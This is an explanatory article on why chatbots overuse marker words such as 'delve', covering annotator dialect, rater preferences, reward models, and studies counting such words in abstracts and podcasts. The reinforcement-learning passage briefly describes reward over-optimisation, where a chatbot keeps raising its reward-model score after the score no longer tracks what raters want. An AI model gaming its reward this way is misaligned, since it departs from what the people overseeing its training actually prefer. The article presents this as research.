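# Why chatbots overuse words such as "delve": annotator dialect, rater preference and the reward model

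## How a chatbot acquires its prose style

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use certain words and phrases far more often than people do. The best-known English example is "delve", and "intricate", "underscore" and "realm" also appear on most lists. A marker word is one that chatbots overuse and whose frequency in published writing rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A lexical tic, the broader term, is any word or phrase that a particular model uses far more often than the context calls for. Readers now complain of larger habits too, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) mentions praise for ordinary questions and headings in the middle of short exchanges. Single words are the easiest to study because anyone can count them. Their overuse comes mostly from how companies train chatbots and whom they pay to help.

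"Delve" drew public attention in the spring of 2024. On 30 March Jeremy Nguyen posted a chart on X of how often the word appears in medical and scientific publications. The Decoder's *Statistics on an empty phrase show possible impact of ChatGPT on science* reported that it was four times as frequent in 2023 as in 2022, but had begun to climb before ChatGPT could have had much to do with it. About a week later the investor Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, wrote on X that he had noticed the word in a proposal a stranger had emailed him. His point, he added, was that "it's a sign that text was written by ChatGPT", though he also disliked the word. Techpoint Africa's *3 reasons Africa needs its own AI strategy* dates the post to 7 April, while TheCable (2024) dates it to 8 April. According to BusinessDay, it drew more than 10 million views. Juzek and Ward (2024),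 in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, cite an 8 April post in which OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged the overuse of such words.

Many of the replies came from Nigeria, most of them on 8 and 9 April. One user told Graham that "delve" was normal parlance there. The novelist Elnathan John recalled that teachers had flogged many of his contemporaries for speaking their own languages at school, and found it galling that foreigners now doubted their English. Stephanie Busari, a senior editor at CNN, observed that people who learn English as a second language tend to speak it more formally. Pulse Nigeria's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming ‘delve’ is only used by ChatGPT* records Graham's answer that formal language in emails and essays is usually a mistake, which is a view about style and doesn't settle the factual question. On 16 April Alex Hern of the Guardian suggested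 that annotators in Africa had passed their English on to the chatbot, and within two days the programmer Simon Willison called this "a pretty solid theory". The replies are good evidence that many Nigerians find the word unremarkable, but they are weak evidence about how often Nigerians use it compared with other people, and no evidence about how it got into ChatGPT.

### One prompt through the stages of training

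OpenAI published the fullest early account of the training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, was made. One of the paper's sample prompts is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose one possible answer advises the reader to "delve into a new skill" and another says "try a new skill". The stages of training differ in how they can affect the odds of each phrase, and in whose habits influence those odds.

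Training begins with next-word prediction. The developer runs a vast body of text, much of it from the web, through a neural network and adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Given the career prompt, it continues the sort of page on which such a line might appear, and that could mean five ideas or four more questions of the same kind. If people who write career advice online use "delve into" in one article out of fifty, the base model will use it at roughly that rate when it imitates career advice. Genre therefore matters a great deal. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper about a different tic (emphatic self-correction), points out that a substantial part of web text is copywriting and motivational posts, where a question about enthusiasm for one's career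 would fit well.

Dialect can also enter here without any annotator. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, an essay quoted on the blog ayjay, gives a version of the Nigerian theory in which the models are trained on internet text, some of it written by Nigerians, who are one of the world's largest English-speaking populations.

Post-training is everything a developer does to the base model afterwards, and it turns the base model into an instruct model, which answers as an assistant. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. People hired to write or judge answers are called annotators, and those who judge them are also called raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. The set of examples covered roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the model on it sixteen times.

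An annotator who gets the career prompt writes five ideas in her own words. If she would naturally write "delve into", the phrase enters the training data and becomes more likely in similar answers. Writing examples is the only part of the process that lets an annotator's own vocabulary reach the model directly, including words the model would otherwise hardly ever have produced. Although thirteen thousand answers are very little text compared with the web, they were the model's main examples of how an assistant sounds, so a habit shared by a handful of annotators could plausibly influence the model more than its share of the text would suggest.

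Example answers need not come from people, and a chatbot can pick up the habits of whatever wrote them. In an unusually clear case, Hamilton and Mimno's *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) traces a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. The study concerns names and plots, but a model could pick up a favourite verb in the same way. ChatGPT's training examples are not public, so outsiders cannot run the same search for "delve".

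Preference tuning comes next and uses judgements of which answer is better. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the career prompt, and a rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The rater writes nothing, so her fondness for "delve" has no effect if none of the answers contains it, but if two do and she ranks them a little higher, the data will reflect that preference. A rater in Lagos therefore cannot introduce an idiom of her own by ranking, though she can promote one that the model already produces because it picked it up from the web or from somebody's example answers. "The annotators taught ChatGPT their English" thus combines two claims, that annotators introduced words through example answers and that they promoted words through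 ranking, and evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the other.

Researchers also influence raters' preferences. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues state that they were training the model towards their own preferences as well as the raters'. They give an example that resembles a lexical tic. InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it listed possible outcomes without committing to one. The researchers suspected that raters had rewarded hedging because the instructions told them to reward epistemic humility, but they did not test this. Working conditions may also shape raters' preferences. Juzek and Ward suggest that a hurried rater might treat certain words as a sign of quality, because spotting a word is quicker than checking an argument.

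Raters cannot read every answer a model produces in training, so in the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict which answers they would prefer. OpenAI built its reward model from a fine-tuned language model, altered to take a prompt and an answer and return a single number. The difference between two answers' numbers represents the log odds that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one. If an answer containing "delve" scores 1.3 and a plainer one scores 1.1, the reward model is in effect predicting that 55% of raters would pick the one with "delve".

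InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four-fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the new raters' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. Most of what the models learned was evidently common to the group. But a reward model learns only from the comparisons, so it can reward any feature that tends to appear in winning answers, even if no rater noticed or liked it. If careful answers in the data often contained "delve", the word could raise the score of a careless one.

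Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot answers the career prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm (OpenAI used one named PPO) makes high-scoring wording more probable. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage. A small bonus for "delve" can affect training many times without a person reading the answers. OpenAI added a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, because a chatbot can keep raising its score after the score has stopped tracking what raters like. Developers can also repeat the cycle, and raters in the second round then choose among answers in which the favoured wording is already more common. Despite these hazards, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

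Many developers now use a shorter method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DPO trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For the career prompt, training makes the preferred answer, including the word "delve", more likely relative to the rejected one. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports that Meta used DPO for Llama 3. Its experiments use a Llama model because Meta had released versions from both before and after tuning. A separate reward model cannot cause overuse in a model tuned purely by DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open whether DPO has a problem equivalent to over-optimising a reward model's score.

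Finally, the rater may be a machine. Companies say little about who judges answers for their commercial chatbots, but open collections of preference data record it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) lists two that rely on GPT-4-class models, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, and two that rely on people, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. When the rater is a model, another chatbot grades the career answers against a set of criteria, and its grades reflect the preferences it acquired in its own training. Some of those preferences may come from people who rated answers in an earlier year.

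Chatbots used as graders can favour particular wordings. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied a Mandarin construction equivalent to "not X, but Y". The study gave two chatbots pairs of answers, one with the construction and one with the rejected X cut out. It scored their preferences so that 0.5 meant a tie and anything higher favoured the construction. Where the context didn't call for the contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still leaned towards keeping it, at 0.63, while GPT-6.1-sol was nearly neutral, at 0.52. Neither chatbot's preference for the construction was stronger where the contrast was needed.

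### What each explanation predicts

Researchers and journalists have offered three main explanations for the marker words, each involving a different part of this process, though post-training may not be the cause at all. More than one explanation can be true, and Juzek and Ward, who list seven candidate causes in their 2024 paper, think several probably contribute.

The annotator-dialect explanation holds that the words are ordinary in the annotators' variety of English and that the annotators passed them on. It predicts that "delve" was more frequent in that variety than in British or American English before ChatGPT existed, and that the words a chatbot overuses change when the company hires its annotators somewhere else. If the annotators passed the words on by writing example answers, the words should already be common after supervised fine-tuning, before anyone has ranked anything. A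 model that learned from Nigerian writers' answers should also show some of their formal usages besides "delve". It would be less likely to pick up slang such as "razz" and "one kind", which Wale Lawal, editor of the Nigerian magazine The Republic, named as typical of Nigerian English in his reply to Graham, because a style guide would almost certainly exclude it. If the annotators passed the words on by ranking answers, there is no reason to expect the other formal usages, because the model would have had to produce them first.

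According to the rater-preference explanation, raters choose texts that contain words such as "delve" over equally good texts that don't. In Juzek and Ward's version, the preference is too slight to notice in a single judgement, but training at scale turns it into a habit. An experiment can test for the preference with pairs of texts that match in content and length. The explanation also implies that the words become more frequent chiefly during preference tuning. It doesn't specify why raters have this preference. They may be young, speak a particular English, or be skimming unfamiliar material for signs of competence. If skimming is the reason, raters in Leeds should behave much like raters in Lagos. A study that recruits only in Lagos could therefore find a clear preference without showing whether dialect or skimming explains it. Distinguishing the two requires comparing raters who speak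 different Englishes and do the same task.

Blaming the reward model means claiming that the chatbot uses words such as "delve" more than the raters wanted. One sign would be that the reward model favors answers containing "delve" more strongly than raters do on the same pairs. Another would be that the words keep becoming more common during reinforcement learning after raters have stopped preferring the results.

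A rater who compares a handful of answers to a single prompt may like a "delve" in one of them, while a person who uses the chatbot every day sees the word so often that it becomes irritating. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that something similar explains the spread of "rather than" in research papers, since comparing two answers can't capture the effect of repetition across many. A reward model could therefore reproduce its raters' preferences perfectly and still lead the chatbot to a style that none of them would have asked for. A test that looks only for scoring errors would miss this kind of overuse.

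The default explanation is that the words come from the pretraining text, on which the base model learned to predict the next word. "Delve" may be rare in research abstracts but common enough in the rest of that text to account for the model's use of it. If so, the base model should use the word about as often as the instruct model does on the same task, and large samples of web text should contain it at a similar rate. Other technical causes are possible, such as the network's architecture or the way text is split into units, but Juzek and Ward remark that these would still not explain why the model overuses these particular words.

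A modified form of the null hypothesis is harder to dismiss. Post-training gives a chatbot a polished, helpful, faintly professional manner, and web pages written in that manner may already have used "delve" often. If raters chose the register and the word came with it, the instruct model would use "delve" far more than the base model does, even though no annotator had written it and no rater had cared about it. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly count this as evidence that raters prefer the word. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to prompt the base model to write in the same register and count again, or give raters pairs of texts that share the register and differ only in the words.

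## The surge of marker words in scientific writing

Scientific abstracts are convenient for tracking changes in vocabulary because databases hold millions of them with their dates, and most follow the same pattern. Word use also changes for ordinary reasons, so a jump in "delve" means little without an estimate of how often people would have used it anyway. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Statisticians had calculated excess deaths by subtracting the number expected in a normal year from the number that occurred. Kobak and colleagues likewise subtracted each word's expected frequency from its actual frequency.

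### Excess words in 15 million abstracts

Researchers collected 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each word, they calculated *p*, the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once. They then projected *q*, the share they would expect in 2024 if the trend from 2021 to 2022 had continued. For example, a word that rose from 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 to 1.2% in 2022 would reach 1.6% in 2024. If a word's share had fallen, they kept the projection at its 2022 level, which makes the estimate of any excess more cautious. They left 2023 out of the projection because chatbots could already have affected that year's abstracts.

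The ratio of a word's actual share of abstracts to its projected share, *p*/*q*, highlights rare words. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected, "underscores" in about 14 times as many and "showcasing" in about 11 times as many. The difference between the shares, *p* − *q*, highlights common words. "Potential" was 5.2 percentage points above its projection, "findings" 4.1 and "crucial" 3.7. Few people would associate "potential" with chatbots, even though its rise involved more abstracts than the rise of "delves" did.

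The gap also sets a minimum for how many abstracts chatbots processed. Rewriting an abstract can add at most one to the count of abstracts that contain "potential". If the surplus is 5.2% of all abstracts, chatbots must have processed at least 5.2% of them, assuming nothing else made the word more common. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because some processed abstracts don't contain the word and others would have contained it anyway.

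A single word misses most abstracts processed by chatbots, so Kobak and colleagues also counted abstracts with at least one word from a group. The surplus was 13.6% for a group of 291 style words, each found in fewer than 2% of abstracts, and 13.4% for a group of ten common words, including "across", "comprehensive", "insights" and "within". They averaged the two to estimate that chatbots processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, or at least 200,000 papers a year. The groups share no words, so their agreement is reassuring, but both results depend on the same projection from 2021 and 2022, and an error in it would affect both.

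The researchers ran the same analysis on earlier years and found other large shifts in vocabulary. "Zika" reached 40 times its expected frequency in 2017. At the height of the pandemic in 2021, 190 words crossed the threshold for excess use, compared with 454 in 2024. The researchers sorted the words by type without knowing which year each came from. The pandemic's excess words were nearly all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while those of 2024 were nearly all style words, two-thirds of them verbs. A new disease explains new nouns, but it's hard to think of an event that would make people write "showcasing" more often. Together, "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars" produced a surplus of 6.9% of abstracts in 2021, about half the minimum for chatbots in 2024.

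The minimum varied widely by country, field and journal. It was about 5% for papers from Britain and Australia and about 20% for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan. It reached 34% for South Korean papers in the journal *Sensors* and 41% for Chinese papers on computation, while *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together came to 7%. Non-native speakers may well use chatbots more, since they have more to gain from help with English. Kobak and colleagues also suggest that native speakers may use them just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the odd words. Their method can't distinguish these explanations because it detects only the words that authors leave in.

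Other researchers have since applied the approach to civil and environmental engineering. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) uses new marker words chosen for engineering abstracts and reports 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025.

### Full papers and the 89% estimate

In August 2026, two members of the original team and a new colleague published a follow-up, *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026). They analysed 1.19 million complete papers from PubMed Central, an archive of open-access biomedical articles. They used the 379 style words from the earlier study, but projected each word's expected frequency from five years of data (2018 to 2022) instead of two, and replaced the simple gap with a tighter calculation.

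Their example is the word "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, when the earlier trend predicted 33%. The old method would give 17% as the minimum share of abstracts processed by a chatbot. But 33% of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and processing those with a chatbot could not add to the surplus. The extra 17 abstracts in every 100 must have come from the 67 that would otherwise have lacked the word. That is 25% of the 67, so if chatbots were equally likely to process either kind of abstract, they processed at least 25% of all abstracts.

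The algebra is short. Let *β* be the share of abstracts that a chatbot processed and *m* the share of those that contain the word. The observed share is then a mixture of the two kinds of writing:

*p* = (1 − *β*)*q* + *βm*, and so *β* = (*p* − *q*) / (*m* − *q*).

Nobody can observe *m* directly, but it can't exceed 1, and setting *m* to 1 gives the smallest possible value of *β*, (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*). For "these" that is 0.17 / 0.67, or 0.25.

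This minimum is close to the true value if nearly every processed text contains the word. No single word is that reliable, so Holzwarth and colleagues searched for a group of marker words large enough that almost every processed text would contain at least one. They treat the result as an estimate rather than a minimum. By this measure, chatbots had a part in 31% of abstracts in 2024, 53% in 2025 and 68% in December 2025. For full papers, the figures were 52%, 77% and 89%, partly because a full paper counts if a chatbot was used on any part of it. In samples of equal length, the estimate for December 2025 was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

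The method can't distinguish a polished sentence from a generated one, so these results don't mean that chatbots wrote nine papers in ten. The number also depends heavily on the projection. In mainly English-speaking countries, 96% of papers in 2025 contained at least one word from the group used to compare countries, and the estimate of chatbot use was 37%. If the projected share without chatbots were one percentage point higher, that estimate would drop to about 25%. In a test on simulated texts, the team recovered the true share to within two points, but the simulation supplied the human word frequencies. The test therefore didn't check whether a trend from 2018 to 2022 still describes how people would write in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption weakens every year. They find some reassurance in a survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of respondents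 in mid-2025 used chatbots for help with writing.

Critics have raised the same difficulty. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites Topaz and Bahl's objection that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many people use chatbots. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026), which reached its own figure by a different method, calls the new estimate unbiased provided the extended trend is correct.

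The rise in marker words appears in the body of scientific papers as well as in their abstracts. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 20 surging words in papers on arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers, often before a journal publishes them. Between 2015 and 2025, the words' frequency rose by 128% in abstracts and 131% in the body of the papers.

### Twenty-one focal words

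Kobak and colleagues inferred the influence of chatbots from the timing of the change and the kind of word involved, without examining any chatbot output. Juzek and Ward did compare the words with ChatGPT's output. They first identified about 7,300 words whose frequency in PubMed abstracts had risen by a statistically significant amount between 2020 and the first months of 2024. Starting with the largest percentage rises, the two independently removed words whose increase was easy to explain, such as "omicron", until they had 50 words with no obvious reason for the increase.

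A word can become more common for no obvious reason without a chatbot being involved. "Mash" became ten times as common, although ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. Juzek and Ward therefore had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each of 10,000 abstracts from 2020 in a couple of sentences, then write a new abstract of about 200 words from each summary. They supposed that a researcher at the time might have worked from notes in the same way. They compared the 9,953 resulting abstracts with the originals and listed the words that ChatGPT used significantly more often than the human authors did.

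In the last step, they kept only the unexplained words that were also on ChatGPT's list, and called the remaining 21 "focal words". They counted each form of a word separately, so the list includes "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving"; "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring"; "showcases" and "showcasing"; and "surpasses" and "surpassing". The other ten are "intricate", "intricacies", "boasts", "comprehending", "garnered", "emphasizing", "realm", "groundbreaking", "advancements" and "aligns".

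The table gives some of their figures in occurrences per million words. The last column is the rate in the abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote.

| Word | PubMed 2020 | PubMed 2024 | Rise | Added per million | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 6,697% | 14.2 | 183.2 |
| boasts | 0.11 | 1.15 | 918% | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| underscores | 4.50 | 45.19 | 904% | 40.7 | 60.4 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 611% | 38.0 | 163.0 |
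| underscore | 7.42 | 36.40 | 391% | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| advancements | 12.49 | 47.17 | 278% | 34.7 | 319.4 |

The 6,697% increase for "delves" is so large mainly because the word was almost absent in 2020. If abstracts run to 200 words, it went from about one PubMed abstract in 24,000 to one in 350 in 2024, which is still rare. "Underscores" had a far smaller percentage rise but added nearly three times as many occurrences. Percentages show which words changed most abruptly, and that abruptness is probably why people noticed "delve" and not "advancements".

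ChatGPT's own word rates can give very unreliable estimates of how many abstracts it helped to write. If every assisted abstract had used the words at the rates in the table's last column, the rise in "delves" would imply that ChatGPT assisted about 8% of abstracts in 2024, while the rise in "underscores" would imply about 73%. "Underscore" was twice as common in PubMed as in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts, which couldn't happen even if that model had written everything. Real authors used other models and prompts, and edited the output. Holzwarth and colleagues make a similar point about two studies that relied on generated text. One estimated that chatbots had affected 35% of computer-science abstracts from early 2024, and the other estimated 18%.

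### Why "delve" fell while "underscore" kept rising

In March and April 2024, several research papers and the posts on X identified particular words as signs of ChatGPT. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked such words month by month in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers. "Delve", "intricate", "realm" and other well-known markers began to decline around April. "Significant" and "additionally", which chatbots also favour but few people had remarked on, kept rising. "Is" and "are", which chatbots use less than people do, kept falling.

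Journals show the same split a little later, because they take longer to publish. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms. Thirty became less common between 2024 and 2025. The table gives the percentage of articles that contain each word.

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
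|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| meticulous | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| intricate | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| pivotal | 5.2 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 17.9 | 18.0 |
| underscore | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 21.0 |
| enhance | 28.1 | 29.2 | 37.1 | 52.1 | 65.3 |

Researchers were evidently still using chatbots, because otherwise "underscore" and "enhance" would have become less common too. Most likely, they learned which words suggested chatbot use and removed them. Another research group had attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have taken time to affect published abstracts, whereas the decline began within weeks of the publicity. Authors can also ask a chatbot to avoid such words. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing" while revising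 abstracts, it used them less but didn't stop using them.

Publicity can't be the whole explanation, because "underscore" was on the published lists by the middle of 2024 and kept climbing. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found it in about 3% of full papers in PubMed Central in 2022 and nearly 30% in 2025. They suggest that authors leave it in because "these findings underscore the importance" sounds like normal academic prose, while "delve" sounds out of place. Changes in the models also matter, since later versions of ChatGPT use "underscore" more and "delve" less. The annual figures can't separate authors' choices from changes in the models. The monthly arXiv figures are better evidence that authors intervened, at least for the first part of the decline.

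Authors were selective about which marker words they dropped after the publicity, so Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, counted words that had not declined, including "additionally", "crucial", "valuable" and "noteworthy". He searched full texts in Dimensions, a database covering all disciplines, and found that the number of 2024 papers with at least two of eight such words exceeded his projection by about 730,000, or 12% of the year's output. As a check, he ran the same search for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which chatbots would not be expected to favour. The number of papers with at least two of these colours was 0.6% below the projection, so better indexing of full texts can't account for the result.

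Gray suggests that authors may drop the famous words because they have learned from the discussion that the words are bad style, or because they want to hide their use of a chatbot. He concludes that the counts don't show which reason is right. Either way, authors remove words they dislike from the chatbot's text before publication, so lists of marker words drawn from papers lean towards words that authors tolerate, and the lists go out of date. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, warns that a list validated for one year doesn't stay reliable for long.

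### Earlier trends and human imitation

Almost all of Juzek and Ward's focal words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT's release. Matsui (2025) looked further back in *Delving Into PubMed Records*, comparing 135 words and phrases that earlier studies had linked to chatbots with 84 stock phrases of medical writing. From 2000 onwards, the stock phrases stayed fairly level. The suspected chatbot terms began rising sharply in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and rose faster still in 2023 and 2024. Part of this rise may come from how researchers choose which words to study, since a list of words that were unusually common in 2024 will tend to include some that were already rising. Matsui notes that translation and grammar tools such as DeepL and Grammarly spread in the same period, but he thinks their influence was probably limited.

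An earlier rise in usage weakens the focal-word percentages more than it weakens the excess-word method. Juzek and Ward measured change from 2020, so their figures include any growth already under way. Kobak and colleagues subtracted a continuation of the recent trend and still found "delves" at 28 times its expected frequency. Their projection can't rule out that a fashion among human writers happened to speed up just after 2022.

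The marker words tend to appear in the same papers, which makes a coincidence unlikely. In 2022, 7.5% of the PubMed Central papers that contained a form of "delve" also contained a form of "underscore". By 2024 the figure was 59%, according to Kousha and Thelwall. About a fifth of all papers contained "underscore" by then, so 59% is about three times what chance would produce. A common source, such as a chatbot, would explain the overlap.

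Comparing marker words with near-synonyms is weaker evidence of chatbots' influence than it looks. In titles, abstracts and keywords in the Scopus database, "delve" rose by 1,360% between 2022 and 2024 while "investigate" rose by 9%. "Underscore" rose by 1,062% and "highlight" by 86%. But "highlight" went from 5.1% of papers to 9.4%, a larger gain in percentage points than "underscore" made. Matsui also lists "highlight" among the words that chatbots may have influenced, so it is a poor guide to how people would have written without them.

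People can also pick the words up from chatbots and then use them unaided. Unscripted speech is the best place to look for this, because speakers aren't reading out chatbot text. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024, revised and enlarged July 2026) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for spontaneous talk. To estimate how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they built a comparison series from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose frequency had followed a similar trend before its release.

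In podcasts on science and technology, "delve" was about 44% above this comparison 13 to 18 months after the release. It was about 30% above in education and business, though the education result could more easily be due to chance, and it did not rise in sport. "Delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the comparison in science and technology and 35% below it in a sample across all subjects, apparently because speakers had begun to avoid the word too. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and the increases lasted for "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase".

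Yakura and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly, with 496 people who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to prefer one of two ordinary synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup", chosen at random for each player. After the game, the players spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles, then described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's synonym 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment is good evidence that people absorb a chatbot's words without meaning to. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because each player took part in only one session.

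People who pick up these words from ChatGPT can inflate the estimates of chatbot use. If a researcher who has read a lot of ChatGPT's prose writes "crucial" unprompted, her abstract adds to the excess even though she didn't use a chatbot, and the estimate, which is meant to be a minimum, is slightly too high. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be small, and the podcast data support them. "Delve" rose by less than half in speech at its peak, while "delves" reached 28 times its expected frequency in abstracts. Researchers may imitate papers more readily than podcast guests do, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The evidence is stronger for "underscore", which fell in science and technology podcasts while it was surging in papers, so a general change in how people talk can't account for its rise.

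Imitation makes it unsafe to accuse an individual author of using a chatbot. Thelwall and Kousha calculated that even if chatbots caused the whole increase since 2021, about one in five of the 2025 articles containing "delve" would have contained it anyway. Juzek urges similar caution in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. He argues that researchers would need either a reliable detector or truthful answers from authors about their AI use to prove that chatbots caused the rise, and he doubts they can count on either.

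The strongest evidence that ChatGPT itself overuses marker words is Juzek and Ward's set of generated abstracts, in which "delves" occurs 183 times per million words, compared with 0.21 in abstracts that people wrote in 2020. But a fully trained chatbot generated those abstracts, so they don't show which stage of training caused the overuse. The surge in PubMed doesn't either, because it would look the same whether annotators had written "delve" into the example answers, raters had preferred it or the reward model had overvalued it.

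## Which stage of training adds the words

To find out at which stage of training a chatbot began overusing a word, researchers need copies of the model from before and after each stage. Nobody outside OpenAI has such copies of ChatGPT, but Meta has released many of its Llama models in both base and instruct versions, which share the same architecture, tokenizer and pretraining. If the instruct version uses "underscore" far more often than the base version on the same task, post-training is the likely cause.

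Comparing a base model with its instruct version doesn't show which part of post-training added the words, because post-training includes example answers, preference data, safety training and practice in using software tools. The comparison can also mislead because the two models respond differently to the same prompt. Given the first half of an abstract, an instruct model will usually finish it, while a base model may repeat a sentence, drift to another topic or produce whatever tends to follow an abstract on a web page. "Underscore" tends to appear in conclusions, so a model that reliably reaches a conclusion will use it more, even if post-training didn't change its vocabulary.

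### How common the words are in ordinary text

If marker words were already common in the pretraining text, post-training would explain little of their overuse. Juzek and Ward (2024) compared abstracts they generated with ChatGPT-3.5 to four large collections of text. The table gives occurrences per million words, averaged over all the years each collection covers.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | arXiv abstracts | News and transcripts | PubMed abstracts | Wikipedia |
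|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| advancements | 319.4 | 22.5 | 2.6 | 15.5 | 1.1 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| underscores | 60.4 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| realm | 10.7 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

"Delves" was 57 times as common in ChatGPT's abstracts as on arXiv, which had the highest rate of the four collections. Juzek and Ward say that ChatGPT's rates far exceed those in all four, which is true for most of the 21 focal words. But "boasts" is more common in news than in ChatGPT's abstracts, and "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" are more common on arXiv. A little borrowing from another genre would be enough to explain ChatGPT's rates for those four words.

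None of these collections is ChatGPT's training text, which OpenAI has not published, and they contain little of the marketing copy and self-help writing where "delve" might be more common. But "delve into" is also rare in general web text. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, sampled 100,000 documents from each of two broader collections, The Pile and Dolma, which developers have used to train open models. The phrase appeared about 0.6 times per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in The Pile and about 4 times per million in Dolma.

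That makes it very unlikely that ChatGPT simply uses the word as often as its training text does on average. The word could still come with a particular register, and testing that requires text written by a base model.

### What Llama 2 found predictable

Juzek and Ward's first before-and-after test measured per-word entropy rather than word counts. Entropy is how widely a model spreads its predictions for the next word, so a low value means the model was confident about what came next. They gave the 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT-3.5's versions of them to two versions of Llama 2, base and chat (Meta's name for the instruct model), and calculated the entropy for each. They later repeated the test on Llama 3 and 3.1.

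| Model | Human abstracts, base | Human abstracts, chat | ChatGPT abstracts, base | ChatGPT abstracts, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.616 | 1.051 | 1.633 | 0.886 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.862 | 1.174 | 1.928 | 1.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.854 | 1.731 | 1.838 | 1.653 |

The drop after post-training was larger for ChatGPT's abstracts (0.747) than for the human abstracts (0.565). This difference matters because post-training made Llama 2 more confident about everything, so a drop for ChatGPT's abstracts alone would mean little. The two kinds of text were about equally predictable to the base model, but ChatGPT's was clearly more predictable to the chat model. Meta's post-training had evidently moved its model towards the sort of prose that OpenAI's model writes. The architecture can't account for the change, since it stayed the same.

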